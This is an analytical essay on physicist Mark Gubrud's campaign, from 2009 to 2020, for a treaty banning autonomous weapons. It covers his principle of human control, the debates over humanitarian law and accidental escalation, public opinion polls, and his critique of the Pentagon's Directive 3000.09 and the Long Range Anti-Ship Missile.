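# Mark Gubrud's campaign against autonomous weapons, 2009 to 2020

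## Who Mark Gubrud is and how he came to oppose autonomous weapons

Mark Gubrud is an American physicist who has campaigned for an international treaty against autonomous weapons. He accepts the definition in a 2012 Pentagon policy directive, which says that an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A remote-controlled drone does not qualify, because a person picks the target and fires. Gubrud (2013), in *How can we limit the threat posed by military robotics?*, wrote that the machine would have to find and identify a target, designate it for fire, and decide whether, when and how to attack, all by itself. He added that some weapons of this type already existed, and he saw booby-traps and mines as an old kind of lethal robot.

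Much of the dispute about these weapons concerns international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and attack only military objectives (the duty of distinction), and it forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage (the duty of proportionality). The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2020) reports that states have discussed autonomy in weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of academics, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, not to be confused with the ICRC, the Red Cross), had taken up the issue earlier, and Gubrud did much of his campaigning with them.

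Gubrud was working in the University of Maryland's physics department by 1997 and completed a doctorate there in 2010. His contributor page at The New Atlantis, *Mark Gubrud*, lists his field as low-temperature and nanoscale experimental physics. According to the biography for his 2013 talk *Stopping Killer Robots*, he taught physics as an adjunct at the University of North Carolina before joining Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security as a postdoctoral researcher. He later returned to the University of North Carolina as an adjunct professor in its curriculum on peace, war and defense.

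### The 1988 proposal

Gubrud traces his opposition to autonomous weapons to July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. He was then an intern with the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington group that works on arms control. He told the story in a 2016 guest essay for IEEE Spectrum, *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*. Human error seemed to him to be the deciding factor, but he also blamed heavy reliance on complicated automated systems by people who were short of time and unsure whether they were in danger. He regarded this as the classic recipe for an accidental war.

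The case is a slightly odd basis for a ban on machine decisions, since a person gave the order to fire and a rule requiring a human decision would not have saved the airliner. The incident better supports a related worry of Gubrud's, that when combat runs at machine speed, the people nominally in command can no longer control it.

His work at the federation concerned nanotechnology, the engineering of very small structures, and he had to propose ways to control its military uses. He looked for things the new technologies would make possible that differed in kind from existing arms, rather than trying to ban "teeny-tiny Kalashnikovs". One of his first ideas was a ban on machines deciding by themselves to kill. He thought most people would already agree with it. It also marked a line clear enough that a treaty might halt the arms race there, before automated combat became too fast and complex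 for humans to control the forces.

Writing 28 years later, Gubrud recalled that when he raised the idea in 1988, people mostly stared, and military people angrily denied that anyone would let a machine choose when to fire and at whom. Their denial was not quite true even then, because the US Navy had the CAPTOR mine, which launched a homing torpedo at a passing submarine on its own. But Gubrud acknowledges that the American military resisted such weapons for many years because it worried about whether they were legal, whether it could control them and whether they would endanger its own side. It phased out or cancelled CAPTOR and, later, LOCAAS, a small cruise missile meant to loiter over a battlefield and search for tanks or people.

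### The 1997 paper

Gubrud set out the wider danger in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper whose abstract he submitted to the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He was arguing with Pentagon planners, who expected a "revolution in military affairs" in which precision missiles, advanced sensors and computers would guarantee quick victories. They also anticipated new "global peer competitors" between 2005 and 2025. Gubrud thought they had drawn the wrong lesson from the 1991 war against Iraq, which was outnumbered and had no allies and technology a generation old. He wanted to know what would happen between two sides of about equal strength.

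The danger he described depends on making weapons without people. He considered two technologies that could do this. One was the assembler, a hypothetical machine that builds products molecule by molecule, including copies of itself. The other was artificial general intelligence, which he defined as "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". These systems would also have to acquire and reason with general knowledge, and be usable in nearly any part of an industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence or planning a battle.

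Gubrud wrote that during the Cold War, reliance on human workers limited how fast a country could arm. Even workers who believe the enemy is evil get tired, make mistakes and go home, and some resist futile arms races and senseless wars. If computers replace them, the factories and the forces can run themselves, and a government can order them into action "without delay or resistance". A fully automated production system can also, in principle, build more of itself, and assemblers would do this extremely fast. Gubrud gave fifteen minutes as a possible time for one generation of machines to copy itself, and he estimated that a build-up limited only by the available matter and energy might take as little as a day.

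With growth of that kind, each generation of delay roughly doubles a rival's advantage in forces. On Gubrud's figures, a country that began one hour late would be four doublings behind, a disadvantage of sixteen to one. He thought that a ratio of only a few to one might be enough for a surprise attack to succeed. Each side would therefore want to start building before the other did, and neither would dare to hold back, a situation strategists call arms-race instability.

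Once the weapons exist, each side is also tempted to shoot first. Gubrud pictured the oceans and the space near Earth full of small armed machines from both sides, mixed together. As their numbers grow, each machine is closer to its nearest enemy and a strike takes less time. An attacker who fires everywhere at once gains an advantage, because the victim's warning signals can travel no faster than light and take time to process. Across land borders, very fast missiles would leave a defender minutes at most. He cited the early nuclear age as a precedent. The Cuban missile crisis came thirteen years after the first Soviet atomic bomb, and by then ballistic missiles had cut the warning of an attack to minutes.

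Gubrud did not think rough equality would stabilize a confrontation between two self-building arsenals as it had the nuclear one, in which each side could expect to be destroyed whoever struck first. The side that moved first might disarm the other, and a country that knew it was somewhat weaker would have its own reason to start early and in secret. He also did not expect any country to escape the problem by winning the technological race outright, because getting the technology a few years early would be very expensive and the followers would not be far behind.

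Nuclear weapons pose a problem for this argument. Gubrud conceded that large numbers of them "ought to serve as a sufficient deterrent", and replied only that it was unclear whether commanders would stay calm with forces so exposed to surprise. The timings are also speculative, since they are based on a conceptual machine that, as he said himself, no one was close to building. He maintained that AI alone could lead to much the same dilemmas, but accepted that ordinary automated factories would copy themselves far more slowly than assemblers. At that pace, an hour's delay would hardly matter, though the pressure to arm first would remain over a longer period.

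He proposed that countries let treaty partners monitor their territory, so that everyone could see that no mass build-up was under way, and that they set this up in peacetime, before a confrontation made it impossible. He also wanted them to ban weapons in orbit, finish nuclear disarmament and eventually create a single international security system. These proposals do not include a ban on machines deciding to kill, the idea he dates to 1988.

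### The phrase "artificial general intelligence"

Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" without claiming to have invented it. His 1997 paper contains the earliest use known to Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the phrase. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel invites readers to send him any earlier examples.

The AI field adopted the term independently of Gubrud. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and they wanted a less provocative title than their working one, "Real AI". Goertzel emailed his friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book appeared in 2005. In the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser 2013), Goertzel describes how a workshop in 2006 and annual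 conferences from 2008 brought together a research community under that name. He learned of Gubrud's paper only after adopting the term, and the two men first met at the 2009 conference.

The meaning of AGI has changed since then. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complaining that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious. Agüera y Arcas treats the breadth of a system's abilities as separate from its level of intelligence. Gubrud's definition combined the two by requiring both general knowledge and a capacity at least equal to the brain's, and it did not include consciousness.

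### From the 2004 article to the Berlin Statement

Gubrud published his call for a ban with Jürgen Altmann, a physicist in Dortmund. In *Anticipating military nanotechnology*, Altmann and Gubrud (2004) surveyed what military visionaries were promising, from rifles that fire small self-guided missiles to flying mini-robots that scout ahead of troops. They noted that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was aiming for computing systems that learn and decide autonomously in new situations. They wrote that autonomous "killer robots" should be prohibited and that "a human should be the decision maker" in any attack on a target, a passage Gubrud later quoted in his IEEE Spectrum essay.

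By then, the American use of armed drones, which began in 2001, had made the question more pressing, and other academics were arriving at similar views. In *Predators or plowshares* (spring 2009), the philosopher Rob Sparrow urged people to start thinking about an arms control regime for robotic weapons. That September, Sparrow, Altmann, Peter Asaro and Noel Sharkey founded ICRAC in Sheffield. Gubrud was not one of the founders.

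In ICRAC's cautious *Mission Statement* (2009), the four men called for an urgent discussion about arms control for military robots and proposed five topics for it. One was a prohibition on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems, to which they added that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". The others were the risk that robots would lower the threshold of armed conflict, limits on remotely controlled weapons, a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons, and a ban on robot weapons in space.

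A year later ICRAC held a workshop in Berlin. AI researchers, arms control specialists, human rights advocates and government officials took part, according to ICRAC's extract from the *New York Times* (2010). The date is slightly uncertain. Moral Machines' *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010), a blog post of 25 September, quotes the resulting statement and places the workshop in the week just past, but ICRAC dates the statement's endorsement to October.

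Gubrud presented the first version of what became the Berlin Statement. In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, Gubrud (2012) recalls telling the participants that "machines shall not decide to kill" could be the core of a convention on robotic weapons. He called this the principle of human control, and he wanted the group to declare it as something new rather than derive it from existing law. It is unclear how much of the final wording is his, because the published text lists its signatories but doesn't name a drafter.

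In that text the participants stated their own position that it is "unacceptable for machines to control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force or violence in war, and that at least one person must be personally and legally responsible for every such decision. Gubrud emphasizes the shift from "propose" to "believe". He has a point, but the 2009 founders had already written the unqualified sentence about machines and killing, though they put it in a list of topics. The change in scope seems at least as important. The founders' sentence covered only killing people, while the Berlin signatories extended the rule to force that injures or incapacitates, to starting combat between military units, and to starting a war.

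The signatories wanted to prohibit armed autonomous weapons outright, but for remotely operated weapons they asked for limits on range, payload, numbers, endurance and how small they could be. FindLaw's *When Machines Kill*, a legal commentary on the workshop, explains the reasoning with the example of a drone strike in Pakistan, where someone at a monitor in Langley, Virginia, decides to fire, so the decision and the responsibility remain human.

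The signatories allowed exceptions even to this prohibition, where militaries had long used automation or where it was needed to protect human life from an immediate threat, and they expected negotiators to work out rigorous definitions. But they rejected in advance the argument that robots must be free to decide for themselves in order to defeat other robots. If the rule made armed robots less effective in combat, particularly against each other, the signatories would welcome that.

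Every member of ICRAC endorsed the Mission Statement, but the stronger Berlin Statement passed only by a majority vote of the workshop. Participants disagreed about its details and about the ethics and political strategy behind it, and some could not vote because of the institutions they worked for. Twenty-one people signed it, including Gubrud and all four founders.

Gubrud's own views went further than anything ICRAC had voted on, and he began the 2012 essay by warning that the group had not endorsed it. He argued there that opponents of autonomous weapons could not derive their case from humanitarian law at all, and he proposed a human right not to die by a machine's decision. Most of the posts from 2013 and 2014 on ICRAC's *Mark Gubrud* page are also commentary under his own name. He did speak for ICRAC in April 2015, when he read its opening statement to the CCW experts in Geneva. ICRAC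 described him then as a guest, although his biography from two years earlier lists him as a member.

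## The case for a ban: human control and the danger of war

Gubrud wants a ban because he thinks it is wrong for a machine to decide to use violence against people, and because he thinks rival forces of autonomous weapons would make war more likely and harder to stop. He set out the moral argument most fully in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay that ICRAC posted on 19 November 2012.

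### What the laws of war leave open

Opponents of autonomous weapons often say that a machine cannot obey humanitarian law, because it cannot tell a civilian from a fighter or judge whether civilian deaths are proportionate to a military gain. Gubrud doubted that this could support a complete ban. Soldiers also misjudge a figure in the shadows, especially under fire, and the law does not demand perfection of them. Proportionality is harder for a machine, but human commanders also have little to guide them beyond past cases and the prospect of a later review. Programmers could put the past cases in a database. A commander who knew a weapon's limits might also judge proportionality in person and accept some risk of error, as commanders do when they send soldiers.

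Gubrud himself gave an example that favored autonomous weapons. If the alternative were to drop a 500-pound bomb on a building where there might be civilians, a robot that could recognize people carrying weapons would probably kill fewer unarmed people. A remote-controlled robot might do better still, but its radio link could fail, or it could be too small to send back a clear picture. Gubrud concluded that worries about accuracy are reasons to regulate autonomous weapons and introduce them slowly, and that a ban must be based on some other principle.

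Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, goes further in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He thinks robots could eventually obey the law better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of the target. It has no fear or desire for revenge, and it can combine information from many sensors quickly. It can also avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information into what they already believe. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, the incident that led Gubrud to oppose autonomous weapons. Arkin considers a ban premature but supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. He described his own work as "baby-steps", and his evidence was slight, consisting of a prototype that his laboratory had tested in simulation.

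Gubrud answered a similar argument by the blogger Joshua Foust in a 2013 ICRAC post, *Foust's case for killer robots engaged*. He wrote that for the immediate future AI could not come close to the human judgment needed to understand behaviour in combat, so giving machines more latitude would only loosen responsible control. This claim was about the technology of 2013, and progress in AI has weakened it more than any other part of his case.

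Rob Sparrow, in *Robots and respect* (2016), thinks machines can already tell military from civilian targets reliably in submarine warfare or air combat, where there are few civilians and the targets have distinctive signatures. The problem is much harder in a city. A man with a rifle may not be a combatant, and a badly wounded soldier, whom the law protects, can look like one lying in ambush. Sparrow also rejects Arkin's standard that machines need only do better than the average soldier. If soldiers typically kill three civilians for every ten combatants, that doesn't excuse someone who negligently kills two. Arkin's standard is enough only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

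### The four principles

Gubrud proposed declaring new principles instead, arguing that the threat itself was new. He offered four, and admitted that they overlapped and that their wording was not final.

The first is human control, the rule he had taken to Berlin. Here it covers any decision to start using violent force against people or to oppose their will. He also applied it to machines attacking other machines, because robots fighting robots would still be carrying on a human conflict. He objected as well to machines that determine an attack by narrowing the options, which extends the principle well beyond the weapons in the Pentagon's definition. Armed forces increasingly use AI systems that recommend targets and when and how to attack them. An officer who approves such a recommendation has formally made the decision, but may have controlled very little of it.

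The principle of human responsibility is stricter than the Berlin Statement's demand that someone answer for every such decision. Gubrud preferred that exactly one person be answerable for force against a particular person or object at a particular time and place. He thought a commander could not accept responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon might do in circumstances that no one could fully anticipate. He called doing so a pretence, and he did not think that confining the weapon to a certain area or period would change that.

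In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016), the philosopher Vincent Müller replies that people routinely live with gaps in responsibility. If engineers build a bridge with proper care and an exceptional flood destroys it, no one is to blame, and no one concludes that bridges should be illegal. He would set technical standards for the weapons, punish makers and users who ignored them, and treat the remaining deaths as accidents. He also expects the machines' digital records to make war crimes easier to prove.

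This deals with malfunctions better than with Gubrud's complaint. Gubrud also worries about a weapon that works exactly as designed and kills someone whom no person chose. Müller would hold the commander who released it responsible. They disagree about whether a general order to attack can count as a decision about each person who dies.

Gubrud's list includes human dignity, which he takes to mean a right not to be killed, subjected to lesser violence or threatened with force by a machine's decision. Sparrow tries to find a foundation for this idea, starting from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, one person must treat another as a person, and that an attack must express some attitude toward its target as a human being. This relationship between people doesn't exist if the robot does the killing, but if the robot is only a tool, the relationship is between the victim and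 the officer who launched it. The officer may not know who will die, but neither does someone who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates.

According to Sparrow, the remaining argument is one from convention. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead person no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and what counts as contempt depends partly on what people widely believe. He thinks most people already see killing by robot as treating human beings like vermin. He accepts that relying on convention makes the case weaker than critics of the weapons might like, but thinks it is enough to justify a treaty. The argument could weaken, however, if people get used to the weapons.

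Some campaigners have moved toward Gubrud's position. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* (2019) cites his essay and recommends putting dignity ahead of the risk to civilians when arguing against the weapons. Kevin Jon Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) challenges all arguments of this kind, including the claim that a decision to kill requires someone who can suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. Gubrud made a version of that claim in his essay, writing that "anger humanizes violence" and that even a drone operator in a padded chair accepts the burden of killing.

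His last principle, human sovereignty, concerns humanity's control over its own conflicts. He argued that wars end when people decide to stop, because they can no longer bear the losses or have come to doubt their cause. An automated force would follow military doctrine, and he doubted that governments would tell it when to back down, or would even know how to. This argument is a prediction, since a single autonomous missile does not threaten human sovereignty. Gubrud acknowledged that an automated war machine seemed far removed from the military robots of his day, but he thought that delegating such decisions would logically lead to one.

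### Weapons near the line

Gubrud examined several existing weapons that make the principle of human control awkward to apply. Guns such as the Phalanx, which defend ships against incoming missiles, have to fire faster than a person can decide. He thought the case for allowing them was compelling when they directly protect human lives, but he wanted them off until there was warning of an attack and under constant human supervision after that. This exception conflicts with what he says about responsibility, because the officer who switches on the gun accepts responsibility in advance for what it shoots. He also reported that people supervising such systems had often failed to stop a mistaken attack, with deadly results.

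A homing missile raises a different problem. Engineers could enable it to detect people near its target and call off the attack. That would make it safer, but the machine "would in effect be deciding whether to kill". Gubrud did not resolve this problem, though his own wording offers a solution. His principle requires a person to decide to *initiate* violence, and a missile that can only abort an attack ordered by a person does not initiate it.

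This solution doesn't work for sensor-fuzed weapons, which release a few submunitions that each detect and engage a target. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts these weapons if they contain fewer than ten submunitions, and if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to engage a single target object, and can destroy and deactivate itself. The negotiators thought such weapons less dangerous to civilians than ordinary cluster bombs. Gubrud observed that, by the same reasoning, it would be hard to object to making them even more discriminating, although they already seem to fit a reasonable definition of an autonomous weapon.

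He responded to all of these cases by saying that every clear rule has a grey zone around it, and that the important thing is to draw the line somewhere. That is a fair reply to the claim that hard cases make a ban impossible, but it helps negotiators less, since militaries are most likely to want the weapons in the grey zone.

### The Martens Clause and public opinion

Gubrud later sought a legal basis for his principles in the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899. Under the clause, people in war still have the protection of the principles of humanity and the public conscience where no treaty covers a case. In *Stopping killer robots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 2014, Gubrud argued that autonomous weapons offend both. He said that his demands for control, responsibility, dignity and sovereignty "fit naturally into the traditional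 law of war".

That is hard to reconcile with the 2012 essay, which presented the principles as new. The conflict is partly resolved by the fact that his earlier concession mainly concerned distinction and proportionality. The Martens Clause exists for threats that the detailed rules did not foresee, so new principles could enter the law through it. But if the weapons already violate the clause, a treaty would only confirm an existing prohibition, whereas if the principles are new, states that don't accept them remain free to build the weapons. Gubrud can argue for a treaty without claiming that the weapons are already illegal.

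Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made similar use of the clause in a 2013 report, which the ICRC excerpts, and warned that taking humans out of the loop "also risks taking humanity out of the loop". Whether the weapons violate the clause was still an open question in 2015, when the chair of the CCW talks invited an expert to address it. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) is based on that testimony.

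If public conscience matters legally, opinion polls are one way to try to measure it. In *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the political scientist Charli Carpenter reported a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans from 10–12 May 2013. Respondents were told that people pilot drones remotely, but that several nations were developing weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop". They were then asked how they felt about "the trend toward using completely autonomous" weapons in war. 39% were strongly opposed and 16% somewhat opposed, while 10% were strongly in favour, 16% were somewhat in favour and 18% were unsure. In answer to a second question, 53% supported a campaign for a global ban and 19% opposed it.

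Carpenter varied the wording to test whether the phrase "killer robots" was frightening people, and found no significant difference. A separate post, *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013), reported that opposition was highest among active-duty troops, a result Gubrud has emphasized.

Carpenter's survey question did not mention what a country might lose by refusing the weapons, such as soldiers' lives or parity with an enemy. Michael Horowitz asked the public a version of the question with additions, and argued in 2016 that opposition was softer than it had appeared. Carpenter disputed his approach in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), but credited her survey as his starting point.

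International polls found similar majorities. In Ipsos (2019), 61% of 18,795 people opposed using the weapons and 22% supported it, but the answers varied a lot by country. In India 50% were in support and 37% were opposed, Israelis divided evenly at 41%, and 60% of the Chinese sample was opposed. A December 2020 poll of 28 countries, described in Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021), found 62% opposed and 21% in support. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, commissioned the 2020 poll.

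These numbers show that the weapons are unpopular in most of the countries polled, but not why. Someone who objects because they think a robot will shoot the wrong person may drop the objection once robots stop making mistakes, but someone who shares Gubrud's view of dignity will not.

### An arms race between machines

In his 2016 essay for IEEE Spectrum, Gubrud accepted that an autonomous weapon might sometimes do less harm than a cruder one. He said people could endlessly debate which would be deadlier overall, "assuming everything else would be the same". But he argued that everything else would not be the same, because each country's weapons would give its rivals a reason to build their own. His main answer to Arkin is therefore that a world full of robots may be more dangerous even if each one behaves better than a soldier.

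Gubrud pointed to the American deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, who said the United States might have to delegate authority to machines if its adversaries did, since humans could not operate at the same speed. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Rogozin, called for weapons that "strike on their own" and cited American developments. This looks like an arms race, with each side justifying its programme by the other's. It is less clear that American restraint would have prevented it. Work acknowledged that commercial markets were driving the underlying technology, so rivals would have had access to it anyway.

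Governments may also be tempted to take more risks with robotic weapons. Sparrow expects them to use these weapons more aggressively in peacetime because no pilot is at risk. But he notes that this applies to remote-controlled weapons too, so a ban on autonomy would not remove the temptation.

Müller grants that weapons which spare the attacker's soldiers make war more likely in the short run, but he expects the risk to fall again as soon as the other side has them. Gubrud thinks the most dangerous moment comes when two such forces face each other. Müller's reasons all concern leaders and commanders who choose to fight. He does not consider a war that starts without anyone choosing it, which is what worries Gubrud most.

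### How a fight could start by accident

For example, two hostile navies might both patrol a strait with armed drones programmed to return fire.

1. A drone on one side mistakes a reflection for a missile launch and shoots at an enemy boat.
2. The other side's network correctly detects an attack, and its drones fire back.
3. The first network now records real losses, which seem to confirm the original false alarm. It extends its attack to the radars and launchers that support the enemy drones.
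4. Officers on both sides see the alarms and then the losses. To find the original mistake they would need data from the enemy, and whoever stops shooting first may lose more ships.

After the first error, every program does what its designers wanted. Neither team could have tested the two systems together, because each kept its software secret from the other. Gubrud thought the risk was not worth taking, though he did not predict that machines would be given authority to launch nuclear weapons or that a war between nuclear powers would necessarily become nuclear.

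The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is the usual precedent. American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Defense One (2015) suggested similar "human circuit breakers" for autonomous weapons. But a stock exchange can stop everyone from trading at once, and no one has that power over two navies. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, wrote that "battlefields lack these fail-safes". The crash is good evidence that separately written programs can together do something nobody intended. It gives little indication of how often weapons would do so, because they fire far less often than trading programs trade.

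Human forces also blunder into fights, but a robot is expendable, so it can let the enemy shoot first. Müller quotes a supporter of armed robots who considered this one of the great arguments for them. Governments might not program robots to wait, however, because in a contest of speed the side that waits may lose its whole force. Gubrud preferred to rely on people. He recalled that in several Cold War crises, one person or a few decided not to escalate, and he thought a machine would have executed its program.

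Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's directive, agrees with much of this in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He measures a weapon's danger by how much damage it could do before a person can correct it. A person who must approve each attack can stop a faulty weapon early, but an autonomous weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and every copy might share the fault. He thinks better testing can reduce such accidents but never eliminate them, and he would keep humans in the system as a fail-safe wherever possible.

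According to Gubrud, Scharre has also suggested that states negotiate "rules of the road" for their autonomous systems. Gubrud replied that people would find it hard to stay calm while machines reported an attack, and that the weapons might be fighting before anyone had identified a false alarm. He added that if governments couldn't agree on a simple ban, they were even less likely to agree on complicated rules.

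The last point is doubtful. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on how their warships should behave near each other, at a time when neither would have given up the ships. A government gives up less by accepting rules of conduct than by accepting a ban, and Gubrud's own ban, with its exceptions for defensive guns, is not all that simple. His point about speed is harder to answer. The 1972 rules were for captains, who could see a dangerous manoeuvre and turn away. Rules for autonomous weapons would have to be written into the software, and each side would have to trust that the other's code followed them.

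## The critique of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

On 21 November 2012, two days after ICRAC posted Gubrud's essay on human control, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09. No other government had published such a detailed policy on autonomous weapons. Gubrud argued that the many readers who took it for a promise of restraint had misread it.

### What the 2012 text required

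Gubrud accepts the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers any weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, even if a person is watching and could stop it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) also created a milder category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. The machine may do nearly everything else, including searching for possible targets, identifying and tracking them, pointing them out to the operator, deciding when to fire and steering itself to the target.

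Much therefore depends on what counts as selecting a target. The Pentagon defined target selection as determining that a particular target or group of targets "is to be engaged". It did not explain how precisely the operator must describe the target or what the operator must do to select it.

The directive has a separate clause for homing missiles. Some of these missiles turn on their sensors only late in flight and lock on to a target without human involvement. The Pentagon classes them as semi-autonomous if their operators follow procedures that maximize the likelihood that the sensor will find only the targets they chose.

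Designers must let the commanders and operators of both kinds of weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the Pentagon did not define. Testers must use realistic conditions, allow for an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. A weapon that cannot finish its attack in the time its commander intended must break off or request instructions.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, before formal development and again before the military fields them. The three officials check five conditions the first time and six the second, including a legal review each time. If the military need is urgent, they can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive any condition except the legal review.

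Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior approval, even if they kill people. Supervised autonomous weapons that protect crewed ships or bases from sudden or massed attacks don't need it either, as long as they do not select humans as targets. The Pentagon also exempted autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment, and it left mines and cyber weapons out of the directive altogether.

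### "Full speed ahead"

Gubrud published his reading of the directive in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in September 2013 as *US killer robot policy: Full speed ahead*. Wired had reported in a headline that a human would always decide when a robot kills someone. Other readers took the directive's ten-year expiry date for a moratorium, a pause to discuss ethics and safeguards. When Gubrud asked the Pentagon, a spokesman confirmed that the policy was "not a moratorium on anything" and that such expiry dates were routine.

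The directive's text supports Gubrud. The expiry clause applied to the document itself, which officials had to renew or certify as current, and did not delay any weapon. The Department of Defense dropped the clause when it made administrative corrections in May 2017. The directive also does not require a person to decide on each killing. Three signatures allow the Pentagon to field a weapon that selects human targets by itself. Gubrud thought the "appropriate" level of judgment might turn out to be a commander's decision to send out a robot and let it choose whom to attack.

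He also thought the directive overrode the military's long resistance to such weapons. At a meeting in 2003, senior Navy and Pentagon lawyers had objected that robots could not comply with humanitarian law, and they doubted they could ever approve autonomous weapons. John Canning, a Navy scientist, proposed getting around this objection by letting robots attack equipment, but not people, on their own. Where people might be at risk, the robot would normally need a human's permission, but a setting would let it act alone in some circumstances. In 2012 an advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, complained of "material obstacles" to the acceptance of autonomy within the department. Ashton Carter, who had commissioned the panel's report, signed the directive later that year.

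Gubrud found the safety requirements reasonable but not much stricter than those for any other weapon. He doubted that the Pentagon could meet them, because testers cannot find every software fault and an enemy will look for the ones they miss.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons worried Gubrud more. Under it, a robot gun that finds people, ranks them as targets and waits for its operator to approve the shot needs no senior review. That approval may be only a spoken OK or a gesture, and a trivial modification, "perhaps a hack", would let the gun fire without it. Gubrud wrote that at least three companies were already selling systems of this kind, and he called the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons "fuzzy and broken".

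The directive contains some protection against this. If an unmanned vehicle loses contact with its operator, a semi-autonomous weapon on board must not attack targets that nobody has selected. Commanders also need specific approval before modifying a weapon to operate outside the exempt categories. But these rules govern what American forces may do, and Gubrud's point was that breaking them would take little work. He expected commanders in desperate combat to turn autonomy up to its highest level.

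### The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which the Pentagon had in development, showed how broad the semi-autonomous category could be. Gubrud (2015) described it in a second Bulletin article, relying on a promotional video from its maker, Lockheed Martin. After launch, the missile steers around unexpected threats and searches for the enemy fleet. It picks out its target from other ships nearby and plans a final approach that should defeat the target's defences. It does all this without contact with any human decision maker, though it may communicate with other missiles and attack with them as a team.

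In December 2013 Gubrud asked officials at a Pentagon robotics competition near Miami whether the missile was an autonomous weapon, which would have required senior review. They did not answer. John Markoff, a New York Times reporter, later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. Gubrud does not report the Pentagon's reasons, but the definitions suggest them. If a person chooses a particular enemy ship before launch, the missile only has to identify that ship and home in on it, and a semi-autonomous weapon is allowed to do both by itself. By April 2015 the missile was entering production, and the military planned to deploy it in 2018.

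Gubrud thought this account left out the hardest part of the attack. If the target is 300 kilometres away and the missile flies at 900 kilometres an hour, the flight takes twenty minutes, in which a warship travelling at 30 knots can cover more than 18 kilometres in any direction. By then the ship could be anywhere in about a thousand square kilometres of sea, and other ships may have sailed into the same area. The missile has to identify which of the objects it detects is the ship the operator chose.

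The missile identifies its target from radar echoes and infrared images, which change with the viewing angle and the weather, and which the enemy will try to distort. Its computers score how well these signals match a database, and the missile attacks if the score is above a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold high, but they can't require certainty, because then the missile would never attack.

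This is why Gubrud regarded the match as a decision. As a hypothetical example, if the software wrongly accepts one unrelated ship in a hundred, and the missile examines twenty such ships before it reaches its target, there is about an 18% chance that it will attack one of them (assuming the errors are independent). A higher threshold for a match would reduce this risk, but the missile would also reject its real target more often. Gubrud compared the missile to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who mistake shadows on a wall for real things. In this comparison, the operator's chosen target is an idea, and the robot "can only take aim at shadows".

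### Autonomy without mystery

Gubrud proposed dropping the semi-autonomous category for homing weapons and treating autonomy as a plain operational fact, an approach he called "autonomy without mystery". Under his definition, a weapon is autonomous if it needs no further human action to complete an attack. This holds even if it hits what its operator intended, which shows only that it has not malfunctioned yet. He used the term "nearly autonomous" for weapons that perform most of an attack themselves but still need a person to say "Go". He thought that human control over these was not meaningful if operators just approved whatever the machine proposed.

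He accepted that many missiles already in service would count as autonomous, and he planned to deal with them through exceptions in a treaty.

Gubrud's opponents included Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the directive, and Michael Horowitz, who would later run the Pentagon office responsible for revising it. After a series of exchanges with Gubrud, the two replied in a 2015 paper. As Gubrud quotes them, they wanted to "focus on the decision the human is making" and to avoid the word "decision" for anything the weapon does, since that might raise "murky issues of machine intelligence and free will". They suggested defining a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets "that a human has decided are to be engaged".

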